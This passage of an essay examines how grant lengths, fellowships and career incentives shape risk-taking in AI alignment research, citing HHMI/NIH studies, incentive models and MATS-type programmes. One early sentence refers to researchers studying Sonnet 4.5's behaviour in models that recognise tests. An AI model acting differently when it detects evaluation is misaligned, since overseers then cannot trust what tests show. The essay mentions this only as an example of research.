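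Part of the problem may be fixable. The reply to Soares recommends that researchers form their own views to narrow the options to a few plausible agendas, then give more weight to other people's judgement when choosing among them. That way, researchers would not each have to invent a strategy from scratch. The reply also predicts that more capable AI will make the risks clearer and turn some theoretical questions into experiments that many people can share. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is an example, since researchers could not have studied that behaviour in models that did not recognise tests.

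Separate efforts can also come together later. In a passage that Arb Research quotes, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, describes a decade in which research partners slowly drifted apart over differences in taste. In spring 2025, Demski gave much the same talk as the year before and discussed it with Scott Garrabrant, a longtime colleague. This time the conversation affected Demski's own research, and discussions with other colleagues soon changed in the same way. Demski felt they had reached "a shared space" after exploring in different directions.

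## How careers and grants favour one strategy over another

A group of researchers can spend ten years exploring different directions only if someone funds them the whole time. Most researchers have to pass a review by a funder or employer much sooner, and its terms affect which projects they can risk starting.

The best evidence comes from US biomedicine. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, appointed the investigators in the study for five years at a time. It funded people instead of projects, so investigators could abandon a line of work without asking permission. The first review was fairly lenient, and those who failed a review got about two more years of funding while they looked for other support. The standard National Institutes of Health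 (NIH) grant, the R01, usually lasts three to five years and pays for a project the applicant has set out in advance, and the funding stops if reviewers refuse to renew it.

The team followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won early-career prizes and held NIH grants. Because HHMI doesn't appoint people at random, the team estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to comparison scientists who looked like plausible appointees. They then compared how the two groups' work changed over time.

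After appointment, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 97% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least cited work from before the appointment. The team took the flops as a sign that investigators were making riskier bets, but flops rose no faster than total output, which weakens that evidence. The investigators' choice of subjects is more convincing, because their papers had newer keywords than the comparison group's and the keywords changed more after the appointment.

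The weighting can only adjust for what appears in a scientist's record. HHMI may have chosen people whose best ideas were about to work, and then some of the extra hits would have happened anyway. Its investigators also had more money and prestige, and the study can't separate their effects from those of the contract's length or the freedom to change direction. All of them were already successful, so newcomers might respond differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, add that the comparison shows that HHMI encourages more risk-taking, but not necessarily that NIH reviewers punish it.

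### Why tolerating early failure encourages exploration

The theory behind the comparison comes from Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*. Someone works for two periods and can succeed or fail in each. A familiar method succeeds with a known probability p. A new method looks worse at first, with an estimated probability q, but one success would raise the estimate to s, which is higher than p. An explorer tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the familiar one. Exploring produces more successes on average if

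q + q × s + (1 − q) × p > 2p

which simplifies to q > p / (1 + s − p). If p is 0.5 and s is 0.75, exploring is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.4. The explorer accepts a lower chance of success now in return for information that helps later.

Whether a person will do this depends on how others reward them. Suppose that q is 0.42. The average number of successes that count towards the reward is then:

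| Terms | Familiar method | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods count | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Funding ends after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.735 |
| Only the second period counts | 0.50 | 0.605 |

Exploring is slightly better if both early and later results count, and clearly better if only later results count. If an early failure ends the funding, the familiar method is better, because the explorer is more likely to fail early and then never gets to use what they learned.

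If a funder paid everyone a fixed salary, nobody would have a financial reason to work. Manso's full model includes this problem. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes people towards familiar methods, so it can either increase or reduce exploration overall. Under the model's best contract for encouraging exploration, the employer tolerates early failure, rewards later success and commits for the whole period. Someone who fails and then succeeds can earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Explorers also need prompt feedback to decide whether to continue.

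In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. Selling near the school could be more profitable, but it required a very different recipe and price, so participants who moved there usually had to experiment before their profits improved.

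| Pay | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits end the game | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

People on a fixed wage explored a lot, but less systematically than those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. 55% of the fixed-wage group kept careful notes, compared with 82% of the other group. The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of the last-ten-rounds contract, and a severance payment restored about half of that loss.

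This experiment is better evidence about cause than the HHMI study because the experimenters set the contracts, but the task was much easier. Players saw their profits after every round, and a session lasted about an hour. An alignment researcher on the same contract might reach the later period without knowing whether any of their work had succeeded.

### Why rewards for visible output discourage risk

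Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why scientists don't already reward each other in ways that tolerate failure. A hiring committee or prize jury sees a scientist's publications but not how hard they worked or how risky their projects were. A scientist with no publications may have taken a sensible risk or done very little. To encourage work, the community has to give greater rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't, and this penalises risky projects, which more often produce nothing.

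In their main numerical example, a scientist chooses an effort e and a risk r, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is e × (1 − r), and a published result has an average value of r. Average output is therefore

e × r × (1 − r)

which is highest, at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of one half. Scientists dislike uncertain rewards, so the value they place on a reward is its square root. A certain reward of 0.25 is worth 0.5 to them, while an even chance of 0.5 or nothing is worth only about 0.35.

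A planner who cared only about scientific output could achieve the full output of 0.25 by giving very large rewards for major discoveries, but many people who took good risks would get nothing. Scientists who set their own rewards prefer a more equal system, even though it leads to safer projects and lowers output to about 0.203. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that too little risk-taking may unavoidably result from what scientists can observe about each other, rather than from badly designed institutions.

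The model assumes that all scientists are identical and that each has a single project. Real scientists can combine risky and safe projects, and may salvage something useful from a failure. However, one of the model's results suggests a remedy. If the community could see how hard scientists worked, even without seeing how risky their projects were, it could reward everyone who worked hard, whatever they found. Scientists would then take the most productive level of risk for the effort they put in.

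Data on grant renewals are consistent with a penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. The riskiest tenth were 11.1 percentage points less likely to win renewal than the least risky tenth when risk meant disruption, 9.5 points when it meant extreme results, and 6.9 points when it meant how far investigators had moved from their earlier work. The penalty was larger in novel areas and for inexperienced investigators, who resemble many people in alignment.

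This is an association, and some of the penalty may be deserved. Someone who moved to a new subject may also have preferred to apply for a new grant rather than renew the old one. But the data include only projects that had already won a grant, so they leave out any penalty in the original competition.

### How long the main routes into alignment last

Many people enter alignment through fellowships that are much shorter than an R01. MATS, one of the best known, places fellows with mentors at AI companies and research groups. Its autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks, and its summer one for twelve. Fellows submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at the end. They can then apply for another six to twelve months of funding, which about 80% of recent applicants received.

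Applicants to the empirical track at MATS take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill, then rank the "streams" they would like to join. Each stream has a research agenda led by one or more mentors. MATS makes offers by matching applicants' rankings with mentors' rankings. A newcomer with an unusual idea therefore needs a mentor who wants to supervise it, and the range of work across a cohort depends largely on who the mentors are.

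AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's fellows spend four months (six in the pilot) on an empirical project that fits the company's research priorities, and they aim to produce a public output. Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists the next cohort for January 2027 and notes that applicants need strong Python skills but no doctorate or published papers. OpenAI's first safety fellowship lasts just under five months, and fellows are expected to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). They get computing support but no access to the company's internal systems. Pivotal, a London programme, is shorter still. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* describes it as nine weeks of mentored research.

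Independent grants let applicants choose their own projects, but they can be short. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made such grants for years, once cited a six-month stipend for independent safety research as an example of a borderline application. That fund is now closing, and EA Funds has launched a replacement. It is open to individuals, and EA Funds promises quick decisions, but the new fund started with only about $1 million and is still raising money.

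Doctorates and laboratory jobs last longer. A doctorate usually takes three to six years, depending on the country, and the student needs a supervisor willing to support the topic. A laboratory job has no fixed end, but the employer sets the priorities.

### Which projects fit

In nine to twelve weeks, a fellow can extend a published experiment or build a small benchmark, but can't develop a theory that needs three months of groundwork before it shows any promise. Fellows can still contribute to theory by taking on part of an existing agenda. ARC, for example, takes MATS fellows with strong mathematics, chooses projects with them according to its own research goals, and expects most fellows to work on more than one project.

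Some fellowships also include a little exploration. In the MATS stream led by Anthropic researchers, fellows hear project pitches, can pitch their own, and have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. The trial helps them avoid an unworkable project, but a week is too short to tell whether a research agenda is sound.

A four- or five-month fellowship is long enough for a complete empirical paper. Over 80% of Anthropic's fellows produced one, which suggests that most projects had a good chance of yielding something publishable, although a paper can also report a negative result. The MATS extension allows more ambitious work, since a fellow who gets the longest version has about 15 months in total. Its 80% acceptance rate makes it look similar to HHMI's lenient first review, but that rate covers only fellows who applied, and those whose projects had failed may not have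 applied.

Even 15 months is too short for some important discoveries. Franzoni and Stephan quote James Rothman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2013, telling an interviewer about "five years of failure" before the first sign of success. They also quote his doubts that young scientists still get support through such a period. Among the routes into alignment, only a doctorate or a secure job could normally cover five such years, and many doctoral students would have to publish something in the meantime. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 would also finish after some of the earliest predicted dates for automated AI research.

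A laboratory job offers the best protection against a failed project, as long as the employer wants the work. DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and gave the technique lower priority in spring 2025, but the team continued. An independent researcher who spent that year on the technique might have had to apply for the next grant with a disappointing result.

Fellowships could protect people more than the model of hidden effort suggests. MATS mentors meet their fellows at least once a week, and research managers also follow most projects, so several people know whether a fellow worked hard on a reasonable idea. The problem comes later, when an employer who didn't see this work compares the fellow with someone who has a paper.

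### Nanda's and Wentworth's advice

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, recommends that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability spend at most a month learning the basics, favouring breadth over depth, and write code from the start instead of reading for months. He then suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, he advises working in sprints of one to two weeks, reviewing each one, and moving to something else unless it went very well. Sprints that keep going well can become full projects.

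Nanda advises new researchers to start with the skills they can learn fastest. Researchers find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but may need weeks to learn whether they were right to drop a project, and months to learn whether an idea was good. Nanda therefore tells beginners not to worry about having original ideas. They can extend an existing paper and try to absorb a mentor's judgement first, and practise choosing their own problems later. Nanda also warns them that the more exciting a result looks, the more likely it is to be false.

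John Wentworth gives independent researchers nearly the opposite starting point from Nanda's beginner, who can borrow a problem and learn to solve it. In his view, independent researchers have to explain their own framing of the problem to people who don't share it, and they can't postpone deciding which problem matters, because that determines everything else they do.

Nanda and Wentworth are partly describing different work. Nanda writes for people in mechanistic interpretability and hopes the advice also helps in other empirical sciences with short feedback loops, and possibly beyond them. Wentworth is mainly concerned with agency and the foundations of alignment, where a two-week sprint would seldom produce a clear result. Their strategies also suit different funding. Nanda's sprints fit inside a fellowship, and the good ones produce a public write-up that helps with the next application.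 Developing a new frame could take years, so it suits a long contract like HHMI's better than a six-month stipend.

Studies of other sciences support some of Nanda's advice. Scientists' hot streaks tend to follow exploration and then focus, though that pattern unfolds over years and may not be causal. The evidence on pivots also favours small changes of direction, which are the kind beginners make if they stay within interpretability. Physicists who switched topics frequently early in their careers had lower output, but they were switching between topics on which they published several papers, not between week-long experiments.

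Nanda bases the specific time limits on personal experience. None of the studies of topic choice compared one month of preparation with three, or two-week sprints with six-week ones. Wentworth bases the advice on experience and a reading of Kuhn. The early history of electricity is a reason to doubt that advice, because experimenters read each other's work without converging. Neither adviser can easily see the people who followed the advice and left the field.

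### Two ways to spend three years

Suppose that a researcher has three years of funding and needs something to show by the end of month 30, when they start writing up their work and applying for their next position. They could follow either of these schedules:

| Months | Sprints first | Long agenda first |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn the basics, do small projects | The same |
| 3–8 | Twelve two-week sprints | Work on one theory |
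| 9–20 | Develop the best sprint | Continue with the theory |
| 21–30 | Continue developing it | Extend the theory if it has passed its test. If not, do six sprints and develop the best |
| 31–36 | Write up and apply | The same |

To test the theory, the researcher names an intermediate result in advance, such as a proof of a special case, and has to reach it by the end of month 20. Suppose they have a 30% chance of reaching it, and each sprint has a 10% chance of finding something worth developing.

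With sprints first, the researcher has a 72% chance of finding a good line of work (1 − 0.9¹²) and then 22 months to develop it. They will probably also have some small public results within the first year. The risk is that they spend all 22 months on something that was easy to start but turns out not to matter much. They will also never find out whether the theory would have worked.

If the researcher starts with the long agenda, they have a 30% chance of a result that no series of sprints would have produced. If the theory fails, they still have a 47% chance of finding something in six sprints, but only about seven months to develop it. Their chance of reaching month 30 with nothing is 37% (0.7 × 0.53), compared with 28% for the other schedule. Without the test at month 20, they might have stayed with the theory throughout, which would have raised the chance of ending with nothing to 70%.

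The choice also depends on how valuable the theory would be. If each month spent developing a good sprint is worth one unit, the first schedule yields 15.8 units on average (0.72 × 22). The second yields 2.3 units from the sprints that follow a failed theory, plus 30% of whatever a successful theory is worth. The second schedule does better if success is worth more than about 45 units, roughly twice what 22 good months would produce. Someone who thinks the theory is worth 60 units should start with it if they care only about the expected benefit to the field. They might still choose the sprints because they can't accept a 37% chance of having nothing to show.

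### Sharing the loss from a failed exploration

A funder who supports many people can accept risks that would be reckless for any one of them. If ten researchers choose long agendas with the same 30% chance, and the agendas fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. With three researchers, it is 66%. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, ten researchers would cost $3 million over three years, three times what EA Funds had when it launched the new fund. A small fund may therefore have to avoid long agendas for the same reason individuals do, unless it coordinates with other funders.

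The funder could also promise six months of extra pay to anyone who finishes without results. In the example, about 37% of the researchers would need it, so it would add roughly 6% to the cost of the programme (0.37 × 6/36). The lemonade experiment suggests such a payment would make people more willing to explore, though less so than removing the threat of early termination.

A payment for failure could also attract people who don't intend to work hard. The funder can reduce this risk by checking on the researcher's effort, for instance through monthly conversations with someone who understands the research, and by asking for a written account of what the researcher tried and why it failed. That account would also save other people from repeating the work and give a future employer something to judge when the researcher has no paper to show.

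For experiments, the funder could approve a study's design in advance and commit to supporting publication whatever the result. Some journals do this through Registered Reports, which accept a study before anyone has collected the data. Gross and Bergstrom warn that this may work against ideas most reviewers disbelieve, since reviewers must approve the design first. They also expect such new forms of publication to help less with theoretical work.

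Larger prizes for success are a less satisfactory solution. In O'Connor's simulations, risk-taking spread more often when successful risky projects earned more credit. But prizes don't help people whose risky projects fail, and O'Connor points out that someone would first have to identify which research had been risky.

Researchers could also split the exploration. Four people doing three sprints each would finish all twelve in six weeks instead of six months, with the same 72% chance of finding something worth developing. If the funder guaranteed all four a place on whatever they found, nobody would lose their position because their own sprints had failed. At least some of them would have to be willing to work on a colleague's idea, and that may be harder to arrange than the funding if Nate Soares is right that alignment researchers can rarely combine their efforts.
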